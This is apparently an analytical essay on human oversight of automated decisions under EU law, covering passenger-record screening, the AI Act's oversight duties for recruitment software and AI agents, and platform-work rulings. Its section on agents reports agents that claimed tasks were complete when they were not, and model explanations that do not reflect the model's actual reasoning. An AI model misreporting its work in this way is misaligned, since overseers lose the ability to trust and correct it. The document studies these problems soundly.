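By 2020 every member state had written the duty to review matches into national law, according to the European Commission. Units relied on internal procedures and the design of their IT systems to make sure that reviews took place. These measures do not specify what a reviewer should look for, so one analyst might discard a last-minute cash booking as harmless while a colleague passes on an identical one.

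The Court was not willing to leave this to each analyst's judgement. It required:

- clear and objective criteria for the review, so that staff can check whether the person may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the processing discriminated;
- a uniform practice within each unit;
- records of all the processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful;
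- a reasonable suspicion before the unit passes anyone on, and no transfer at all if staff have reason to believe that the result is discriminatory;
- priority for the human result over the automated one when an authority takes a decision.

The Directive requires one individual review, whereas the AI Act requires two people to verify certain biometric matches. The Court required checks from outside the review, but not a second reviewer in the unit. The unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national data protection authority can audit them. The officer, the authority and the unit all need enough staff and equipment for their tasks.

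The Court also gave passengers a way to challenge the process. The authorities must enable the passenger to understand how the criteria and the programs work, though they need not reveal the criteria at that stage. The same applies to the criteria the human reviewers use. If the case goes to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to do the same, except where state security is at risk.

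The Directive also requires units to review the preset criteria regularly, and the Court held that they must use their experience to reduce false matches. For example, if reviewers keep rejecting matches from a criterion that flags passengers for taking a cheap indirect route to Lisbon, the unit must reconsider the criterion rather than just keep rejecting the matches one by one.

But another part of the ruling makes this learning harder. The Directive required states to keep all passenger records for five years. The Commission had defended that period partly by arguing that units need a long history of normal travel to refine their criteria and avoid false matches, especially as some threats are rare or seasonal. The Court limited general retention to six months. After that, a unit may keep a record only if objective evidence connects the passenger with terrorism or serious crime. The limit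 protects the privacy of millions of travellers, but it leaves units with fewer records of ordinary journeys on which to test their criteria.

Discrimination is hard to detect for a similar reason. The Directive forbids criteria based on characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion, and the Court extended this to neutral criteria that put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. A criterion about certain routes could have this effect. As with the self-employed loan applicants, the pattern would be visible only across many cases. The units also told the Commission that their systems block or delete sensitive data, so even the data protection officer may have no direct way to measure the effect on an ethnic or religious group. In 2020, four member states had not correctly transposed the ban on discriminatory criteria.

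### Why the Court ruled out self-learning systems

The Directive allows the software to use only "pre-determined" criteria. The CJEU concluded that this excludes machine-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

The Court reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer has nothing to test, and the individual review may become pointless. A passenger who wants to show in court that the result was discriminatory would face the same problem. With a fixed criterion such as "paid in cash and booked within a day of departure", a reviewer can at least check the booking and look for an ordinary explanation. The Court also wanted criteria to take account of circumstances both for and against the passenger.

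It is less clear whether a unit may use a model that engineers trained with machine learning and then froze. The wording of the prohibition may not cover such a model, because it does not change its own criteria once in use. But it could be just as hard to understand as a model that keeps learning, and if so, the Court's concern about opacity would apply in full. A cautious unit would use such a model only if its reviewers could see which features of a booking produced the match.

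### Manual processing of travel authorisations

Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 set up a similar process for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa. Software checks each application against databases and risk indicators, and grants the authorisation automatically if it finds no match. If it finds one, staff at a central unit check that the match is genuine, and a national unit then processes the application manually. Article 26 forbids the national unit to decide automatically on the basis of a risk indicator match, and requires an individual assessment. For some other matches, such as a passport reported stolen, the unit must refuse once the match is confirmed, so the reviewer can correct a mistaken match but has no discretion over the result. ETIAS reviewers decide whether someone may travel to the EU, while a reviewer of passenger records decides only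 whether the authorities should look further. An applicant who is refused knows about the decision and can appeal.

### Slow implementation

Governments were reluctant to carry out parts of the judgment. According to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*, a Commission representative told members of the European Parliament that Belgium could "in principle" no longer keep its existing law, but welcomed the Court's decision to uphold the system as a whole.

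The main dispute was about flights within the EU. The Court allowed a state to screen all of them only while it faced a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise, the state could screen only selected routes, travel patterns or airports. According to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*, the Czech presidency of the Council saw "strong operational reasons" to continue screening these flights, and several governments objected that selecting only some of them had significant disadvantages and wanted to look for alternatives that would comply with the ruling. EU legislators later wrote criteria for selecting flights into Regulation (EU) 2025/13, which covers the identity data that airlines collect at check-in.

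In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board found in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) that some states had begun to adapt but that there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts". The Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, reissued the statement in July 2026 with only an editorial change to a footnote, so its assessment of progress still dates from 2025.

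The Board advised states on how to meet several of the Court's requirements. A police officer's purely subjective expectation is not enough to connect a crime with air travel. Units should look for facts and evidence both before the automated screening and when they review a match. Passengers need enough information to question both the software's result and the human review. The Board also recommended clear rules on when authorities may withhold that information.

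Its advice on independence was stricter, but covers only later requests for stored data. A court or a separate authority with its own budget, staff and knowledge of police work must approve such a request, and an independent officer inside the investigating authority is not enough. By contrast, the people who review automated matches work for the unit that sets the criteria in cooperation with the police. They may know the criteria well, but they also judge their own unit's work, so audits by data protection officers and national authorities are particularly important.

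The exchange of passenger data is expanding. New EU rules with Switzerland and Iceland started to apply on 1 December 2026, according to Nandkeolyar's *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland* (2026). The European Data Protection Board has reminded the Commission of its responsibility to monitor how states apply the Directive, and national data protection authorities have reserved the right to act against states that do not comply.

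## What the AI Act requires of the human overseer

The passenger data rules require public authorities to review each match the software finds, while the AI Act's duties begin with the company that builds the system. Article 14 requires providers to design every high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people to do so. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed both duties in July 2026 and weakened a related duty on training. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the text of Article 14 did not change.

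The Act lists software that screens job applications as high-risk. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through such a system with developers and compliance staff at a bank. The software extracts facts from each CV (parsing), converts the CV and the job description into lists of numbers, scores how closely the two match, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

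Suppose a software company sells this system to a retailer that has 400 applications for a store manager job. The software company is the provider, the retailer is the deployer, and the recruiter assigned to check the system is the overseer.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its "human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Baum and Laux read "effectively" as requiring more than a person's presence. If the recruiter's screen shows only names and scores, the recruiter has little basis for questioning them. If it shows the original CV beside the extracted facts, the recruiter can see, for example, that the software misread a two-column layout and merged two jobs into one.

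Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In recruitment, that mainly means preventing discrimination, not saving the retailer from a mediocre hire. The provider has to consider both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a hurried recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score. Oversight is particularly important for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot sell a system built on poor data and rely on the recruiter to correct the results.

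Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software might display a warning that it could not read part of a CV, and the deployer might have to read 20 rejected CVs every week. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use.

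Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | Example for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it handles foreign qualifications badly, and notice if they disappear from the shortlists |
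| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a high score is not in itself a reason to hire someone |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what the score measures |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview the applicant ranked 180th |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Pause the screening without any automatic rejections going out |

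The ability to interpret a score is harder to provide than it looks. Many screening systems use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers. If list *a* represents the CV and list *b* the job description, the score is

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It measures how similar the two texts are, not how well the applicant would run a shop. An applicant who repeats the advertisement's wording may outrank a better one who describes the same work differently. A recruiter who reads 0.92 as a 92 per cent chance of success has misunderstood the result.

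Punzi and colleagues therefore ask providers what they give the recruiter to help interpret a score, such as the features that raised it or the changes to a CV that would have altered it. This is one of 488 questions in their checklist for Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to apply a few lines of law to a finished product.

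Paragraph 4 concerns what the overseer is able to do. It doesn't mention how much time the overseer has or require anyone to override a score. The recruiter can invite the applicant ranked 180th, but is unlikely to open that CV if the shortlist ends at 20. Like the staff who review passenger matches, the recruiter may never see the people the software missed. A provider could reduce this problem by adding a few randomly chosen lower-ranked CVs to each shortlist, but Article 14 leaves that choice to the provider.

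### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification systems, which identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing data such as facial images with a database. A stadium might use one to find banned supporters. The stadium may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must record who verified the match.

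The word "separately" matters because it affects how many mistakes the second checker catches. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 1 per cent. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate stays at 10 per cent. In practice, the rate would probably fall between the two, because a close lookalike can fool both people. Adding a second checker also means that more true matches are missed. If each checker independently rejects 10 per cent of true matches, the pair will miss 19 per cent, since both have to confirm a match.

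EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there. This is a large exception, because a mistaken match in these areas can lead to arrest or removal from the country. When police use real-time biometric identification in public places, Article 5 still generally requires a court or an independent authority to approve each use beforehand. It also forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect that is based solely on the system's output.

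### What the deployer must provide

Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the system according to the provider's instructions. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

For the retailer, competence and training mean that the recruiter understands both recruitment and the software. Authority means that the recruiter can interview the applicant ranked 180th, even if a manager would prefer the shortlist. "Support" is the vaguest of the four requirements. It could reasonably include enough time to read CVs, since a recruiter needs time to use the other three, but the article doesn't mention time.

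Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's oversight measures. The retailer can assign one recruiter or a team, and decide how many hours they spend on oversight. But it can't ignore the measures. If the instructions require deployers to read 20 rejected CVs a week, the retailer has to arrange for someone to read them.

The protection applicants receive therefore depends heavily on how demanding the provider's instructions are. A provider that limits how many CVs a reviewer may assess per hour protects applicants but makes its product more expensive to use. A competitor that merely recommends "appropriate human review" will find its product easier to sell. Providers must still meet the standard of effective oversight, and deployers must separately monitor the system, but the Act sets no minimum staffing or reading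 time that would stop providers from competing through weaker instructions.

### A weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 applies to AI systems generally, including those that are not high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

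Article 26(2) will still require overseers to have the necessary competence and training, so the change matters more for people who use the system's output without being overseers. A store manager who interviews the five highest-scoring applicants may greatly influence who is hired, yet the retailer might not have assigned that manager any oversight.

Article 4 has applied since February 2025, but Article 26 does not apply yet. Until it does, the retailer's only training duty under the AI Act is the weaker one in Article 4.

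### When the duties apply, and to which systems

The Omnibus moved the date for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the date for AI in products under EU safety law from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Delayed technical standards were one reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

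Systems already on the market are treated more leniently. Article 111 applies the high-risk rules to an older system only if its design undergoes "significant changes" after the relevant date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives this date as now also 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's large border and police databases.

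If the retailer installs its screening system in October 2027 and the design never changes significantly, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to it. A public job centre with the same software would have to comply by August 2030, so an applicant's protection would depend on who was hiring and when they bought the software.

The exemption may be short-lived, because providers update software often. A provider that replaces the language model behind its scores has probably made a "significant change", but the Commission's draft does not define that phrase. Orrick treats it as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. An older system may never have had this assessment. Companies and regulators could therefore disagree about which updates bring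 a system under the Act. In the meantime, the GDPR, including its limits on solely automated decisions, applies to these systems.

### Who is responsible for automation bias?

Article 14 mentions automation bias but not other biases, such as algorithm aversion. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the article appears to be the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and the legislative history does little to explain the choice.

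Their main objection is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. The software company, as provider, must enable the recruiter to remain aware of automation bias, but the causes of that bias include workload, tiredness, training and whether the recruiter has to answer for the outcome. Although the company can improve the interface and the instructions, it cannot prevent the retailer from giving one recruiter 400 CVs on a Friday afternoon.

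Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification. A provider could tell the recruiter about automation bias in a sentence on the login screen without changing how anyone reads a CV. They argue that "effective" oversight requires measures that make the bias less likely.

The paper that raises the objection about responsibility also offers a reasonable reply. The "necessary" training and support in Article 26(2) can be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also address the causes they control. This is the better reading, because the retailer sets the recruiter's workload and would otherwise have no duty to consider its effect. But Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, and a deployer could argue that lawmakers would have mentioned it if they had wanted to include it.

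Proving a breach would be difficult under either reading. One bad decision rarely shows bias, since the recruiter might have agreed with the software for good reasons. Re-running the process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical evidence. An expert could examine the training materials, the interface and the time stamps in the logs. A log showing that the recruiter approved 60 rejections in three minutes would be stronger evidence than any statement about the recruiter's awareness.

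To show that it has dealt with automation bias, a provider might also overcorrect, filling the screen with warnings and encouraging recruiters to reject sound recommendations. Wrongly rejected recommendations would harm both the retailer and the applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may deliberately tolerate some human error to keep people in control, but they would have preferred a rule covering all the relevant biases. As a remedy, they propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

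Complying with the AI Act also wouldn't settle whether the retailer had made a solely automated decision under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after the SCHUFA judgment, a decisive ranking could still count as one, even if the retailer had trained its recruiter and warned about automation bias.

### Who oversees what, and how to judge fairness

Article 14 leaves open who should oversee which part of the system, and when. If a retailer uses software to shortlist job applicants, the recruiter sees the shortlist, but the mistake may have occurred when the software parsed a CV. A technician could test the parsing after each update, and a personnel manager could compare the shortlists every month. The retailer could assign oversight to any of these people. The Act does not specify whether the retailer needs all three, or whether someone must check a rejection before it goes out.

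This vagueness is defensible because Article 14 covers systems as different as exam-grading software and medical devices. A fixed timetable that suited one would be useless for the other, and paragraph 3 links the amount of oversight to the risk. But the flexibility also lets the companies paying for oversight decide, at least initially, how much of it they need.

Fairness is harder still, because the overseer may not know what a fair result looks like. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that sets its own fairness threshold: the selection rate for a minority group should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The ratio of the selection rates is

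0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75,

which is below the threshold. But a single further invitation to a woman would have raised the ratio to 1. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the system had selected 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

As with the self-employed loan applicants, someone would have to compare many cases to detect the pattern. Even then, the threshold does not determine whether the system discriminates, because the provider chose it and EU courts have relied less on statistics than on the context of each case. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the overseer must consider discrimination law and is not bound by the provider's measure.

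This is a lot to expect of a recruiter. A numerical threshold gives the recruiter a reason to raise a concern, as long as the retailer treats it as a signal and has someone qualified to investigate. Even a result above 80 per cent should not end the inquiry, because the system could select men and women at equal rates and still reject most applicants who took parental leave.

### The way out of high-risk status

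Some systems on the high-risk list can escape the rules entirely. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence decisions. The provider must show that the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
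- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment "without proper human review";
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Software that scores applicants on their experience and skills profiles them, so the retailer's screening system could not be exempt. Splitting the system into separate tools would not change this. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format might be exempt when sold alone, but the European Commission would treat it as part of the high-risk system if it passed its output to the scoring software.

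The Commission's draft states that a provider cannot escape high-risk status merely by adding a human to the process. For software that checks past decisions, the draft says "proper" review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer must consider the software's result together with everything that informed the original assessment. The software should explain any discrepancy it flags.

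For example, a benefits office could use software to find completed eligibility checks that differ from similar cases, and have an official re-examine them. That system might be exempt. If an employer used similar software to check its hiring decisions, and the software also evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics, the exemption would not apply, because the software would be profiling the recruiters.

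Laux and Ruschemeier find a gap in this exemption. The provider assesses its own system, and no authority has to approve the result beforehand. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to an exempt system. The official who re-examines the flagged cases may be part of the reason for the exemption, yet the Act doesn't require that official to have training, authority or protection from automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to check the safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption.

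The Commission's later draft guidelines narrow the gap. They interpret the conditions strictly and say that software which recommends an outcome in a specific case is not merely "preparatory". Providers also have to document their assessment, register the system and hand over the documentation if an authority asks. But the guidelines are not binding, and a regulator might not examine a doubtful exemption until the system has been in use for some time.

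### Agents that take many steps before anyone looks

A CV-screening system produces a ranking for a recruiter to act on, whereas an AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. In recruitment, an agent might search professional networks, write to possible applicants, read their replies, reject some applicants and book interviews with others. It may have taken several hundred steps by the time the recruiter looks.

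The Commission's draft guidelines treat an agent's linked actions as a whole if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The provider could not avoid Article 14 by arguing that sending one email is harmless. But the five abilities are harder to apply:

- **Understanding and monitoring.** The agent's behaviour depends on the tools and permissions that the retailer gives it, so the provider may not know all its limits.
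- **Awareness of automation bias.** The recruiter may rely on the agent's own report of what it did. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system contradicted them.
- **Interpretation.** There is no single output to interpret. The agent may explain its choices, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites research showing that a model's explanation may not reflect the reasoning behind its behaviour.
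- **Override.** The recruiter can reverse a ranking, but can't make an applicant unread a rejection.
- **Stopping.** If the recruiter stops the agent halfway, some applicants may have interviews and others no reply. Someone has to decide in advance what a "safe state" would be.

Checking a sample of the steps will often miss serious mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps a day and each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake. The agent will make three such mistakes a day on average, but a recruiter who checks 30 random steps has a 74 per cent chance of seeing none (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). Checking all 300 would find more, but it could take the recruiter as long as doing the work without the agent.

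*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should exercise more of their control before an AI agent acts. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, with dozens of messages an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the agent's purpose, while occasional checks of overall patterns could miss a breach of confidence. Instead, the research leader sets a "normative agenda", which defines the rules, values and limits the agent works within and when it must hand over to a person. Afterwards, the research leader inspects the records and revises the agenda.

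The retailer might allow its agent to invite applicants but not reject them, and require it to hand over any application that mentions a disability. A manager delegates to an employee in a similar way, but an employee picks up many unstated expectations from colleagues and training. Baum and colleagues point out that the agent can't be relied on to pick these up, so the recruiter has to state them.

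They identify four places where this arrangement can fail, which are easy to imagine in recruitment:

| Where it fails | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification | The retailer forgets to set a rule about career breaks |
| Translation | The rule "prefer recent experience" becomes a penalty for parental leave |
| Compliance | The agent has a correct rule but breaks it |
| Inspection | The recruiter reads only the agent's summary and misses the breach |

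It is debatable whether rules set in advance satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight while the system is in use. Such rules may look more like part of the system's design. Baum and colleagues respond that each task has its own phases of instruction, action and inspection, all of which occur during use. Paragraph 3 also supports their view by linking oversight to the system's autonomy. But under paragraph 4, the overseer should still be able to interrupt the system where appropriate. Rules set in advance can supplement that power but are unlikely to replace it, and Baum and colleagues present them as an addition.

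The approach also gives the deployer more to do. *Regulating AI Agents* persuasively criticises the Act for placing comparatively light duties on deployers, even though they choose an agent's tools, permissions and working environment. The retailer's decision to let a recruitment agent send rejections without approval, for example, could matter more than any button the provider adds to the screen.

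### What developers of general-purpose models must do instead

Many agents and screening systems run on general-purpose models. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, so a company that only develops the underlying model doesn't have to design oversight for recruiters. Whoever turns the model into a recruitment system has that duty.

If a retailer's staff set up a general chatbot that isn't classed as high-risk to rank job applicants, the retailer may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose. Under Article 25, it would then take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. Under the Commission's draft, the chatbot's developer can't avoid responsibility by banning recruitment in its terms of service if its marketing or examples promote that use.

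Model developers have separate duties. All must give companies that build on their models certain information about the models' capabilities and limits. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against theft, and test them, including by trying to make them fail. The voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply, lists four risks they must examine. One is loss of control, which covers cases where a model's behaviour escapes effective human oversight.

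The Code deals with oversight mainly inside the developer's organisation. Its Commitment 8 requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is closer to institutional oversight than to a recruiter checking a shortlist.

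The duties on model developers already apply, unlike those in Articles 14 and 26. They took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The recruiter's main difficulty is how little they learn of what the developer knows about the model. The developer gives detailed technical documentation to the authorities on request, but companies that build on the model receive a less detailed version. Punzi and colleagues warn that a provider using a closed model may be unable to gather the evidence to show that its own system complies. With an open model, it can at least examine which parts of a CV affected the score. Article 25 requires certain suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs,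 but a small software company has little bargaining power against a large model developer. A company that can't find out why the model scored an applicant poorly can't explain the score to the recruiter.

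## Platform work: protecting the person who overrides the algorithm

The AI Act will require deployers to give overseers authority, but it does not protect an overseer who loses their job for using it. A separate EU law provides that protection at companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery companies. Workers had been challenging these companies for several years before that law was passed, over accounts that software had flagged.

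### What Uber's reviewers did

When a ride-hailing company deactivates a driver's account, the driver can no longer work through the app, which is much like being dismissed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several such cases on 4 April 2023. Uber had told drivers it was deactivating their accounts because they had committed fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one ruling, the drivers lost significant income and there had been no personal contact. Uber also told them that the decision was final and they could not get their accounts back, as the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains.

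The drivers argued that Uber's decisions were solely automated, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. Uber replied that specially trained staff had reviewed the flagged accounts. The court did not accept this "human in the loop" defence. It found on the facts that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions.

The lack of contact helps explain why such a review achieves little. A driver whom the software flags for fraud may have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road that forced a long detour. A reviewer who never speaks to the driver sees only the data that triggered the flag, and has little reason to disagree with it. If the decision is also final, the driver cannot supply the missing facts later.

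Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, had asked about its "fraud probability score", their earning profiles and how it allocated rides. The court ruled largely in favour of the drivers in both disputes (Lomas, 2023, *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*). It treated ride allocation, pricing and ratings as automated decisions too, and it did not let the companies use trade secrecy to withhold information that the drivers needed to understand those decisions. The drivers' lawyer later complained that Uber was still refusing to comply, and in October 2023 a court ruled against the company again.

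In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

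Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. After the Amsterdam ruling, that review would also have to be genuine. The fine is large enough to make other platforms take notice, but it came four years after the period it covers and does not repay the drivers' lost earnings.

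### Foodinho: the same failing twice

In 2021 the Italian data protection authority, Garante Privacy, examined Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery service in Italy. It looked at the software that allocated orders and a scheme called the "excellence system". Foodinho could lawfully automate these decisions because they were necessary for its contracts with riders. But the authority found that Foodinho had not given riders the safeguards that Article 22 of the GDPR requires in such cases, including human intervention.

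The authority opened another investigation of its own, and Italy's finance police inspected the company in 2022 and 2023. The resulting decision, Garante Privacy (2024), came with a €5 million fine. Eurofound lists the main findings:

- Foodinho did not tell riders that they could contest a decision on their account or ask to have the account restored;
- it still made no provision for human intervention in automated decisions;
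- it shared riders' personal data, including their location, with third parties without telling them;
- it collected that data even when riders were not working and the app was running in the background.

The authority also banned Foodinho from processing riders' biometric data. Foodinho did not contest the order and paid the fine at a reduced rate, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, and the authority gave it another 90 days to make the technical changes.

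Riders had a right to human intervention throughout this period, but it was of little use to them because the company had not arranged for anyone to intervene and did not tell riders they could ask for it.

### What Articles 10 and 11 require

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, regulates how platforms organise their oversight of automated systems. It covers companies that use these systems to organise paid work that customers request. Its main oversight rules apply to systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform cannot avoid those rules by having an employee approve what the software recommends.

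Article 10 requires platforms to:

- oversee these systems and evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how individual decisions affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment;
- have enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to do it and to override automated decisions;
- protect those staff from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their job;
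- take the necessary steps if they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it;
- have a human take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any equally harmful decision.

The last rule is stricter than the GDPR, which allows full automation in some circumstances. It may also cover more than account closures. The Directive's preamble describes "restricting" an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. If software stops offering a courier the busiest shifts because of a low rating, the courier could argue that a person should have made that decision. The platform would reply that it was only allocating work, which software may still do. National courts will probably have to decide when allocating work becomes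 restricting an account.

Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation.

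The deadlines appear to conflict. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March. The reply is due by 24 March. But Article 11 requires the platform to correct an infringing decision within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", which would be 15 March. Perhaps lawmakers meant the decision on the review, since the preamble attaches the two-week limit only to the reply. National laws could and should settle the point, because a suspended courier earns nothing from that platform in the meantime.

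| | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with significant effects | Those that software takes or supports |
| Suspending an account by software alone | Possible under an exception | Not allowed |
| Staff who override the software | No specific protection | Protected from dismissal and other penalties |
| Looking for patterns | Not required by this article | Evaluation at least every two years |
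| Workers' representatives | No role | Take part in the evaluation; can request reviews for workers where national law allows |

### Can an overseer safely disagree?

Suppose a platform's software proposes suspending 500 couriers in a month. One overseer rejects 100 of the suspensions, while a colleague with a similar caseload rejects 10. The first may be more careful or too lenient. A manager who wants to close cases quickly might give that overseer a warning or a worse shift, and the colleague would learn not to disagree with the software. Article 10 forbids such penalties, so it directly addresses the problem in the Dutch authority's insurance example, where a company told its reviewers not to side with policyholders too often.

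The platform must still be able to deal with an overseer who makes bad decisions, but the Directive does not explain how to distinguish bad decisions from legitimate overrides. A fair method would be to check a sample of the suspensions the overseer rejected and see how many were justified. A manager who penalised an overseer for their override rate without looking at any cases would have a weak defence.

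But the reason for a dismissal is hard to prove. If a courier shows facts suggesting that the platform dismissed them for using their rights, Article 23 generally requires the platform to prove that it had another reason. This rule covers people who do platform work but does not mention the office staff who oversee the software, so an overseer has to rely on national rules of evidence.

Article 10 also leaves unclear which staff it protects. It refers to people charged with "oversight and evaluation" but does not specifically mention the employee who decides on a suspension or the contact person who talks to the courier, and a platform could give these jobs to different people. The better reading is that anyone whose job includes overriding an automated suspension is carrying out oversight, whatever their job title. The preamble supports this by describing the right to override as a particular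 part of the overseer's authority. But a contact person who can only explain decisions might not be protected for telling a courier that the software was wrong.

The rule that a human must decide has a similar gap, because it sets no standard for how the person decides. An employee who approves 200 suspensions in an hour could still satisfy its wording. The Amsterdam ruling gives courts a good reason to examine what the employee did, but it interpreted the GDPR, and courts in other countries do not have to follow it.

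The duty to have enough staff may be easier to check. If a platform has 500 proposed suspensions to review a month and each review takes ten minutes, it needs about 83 hours of staff time. If it recorded only 10 hours, reviewers spent an average of little more than a minute on each case.

Platforms can reasonably object that the Directive requires a person to decide on suspensions, with no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports an assault at two in the morning, software could suspend the driver immediately, but the platform must have someone on duty to take that decision. A large ride-hailing company can afford night staff, but a small platform may find this expensive, and a delay could put other passengers at risk.

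### From one mistake to the rule behind it

In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders who missed work, even when they were ill or on strike, by reducing their access to shifts (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A reviewer checking one rider's record would have found it accurate, because the rider had missed a shift. The mistake was in the rule, and finding it required examining how the rule affected riders who were ill or on strike.

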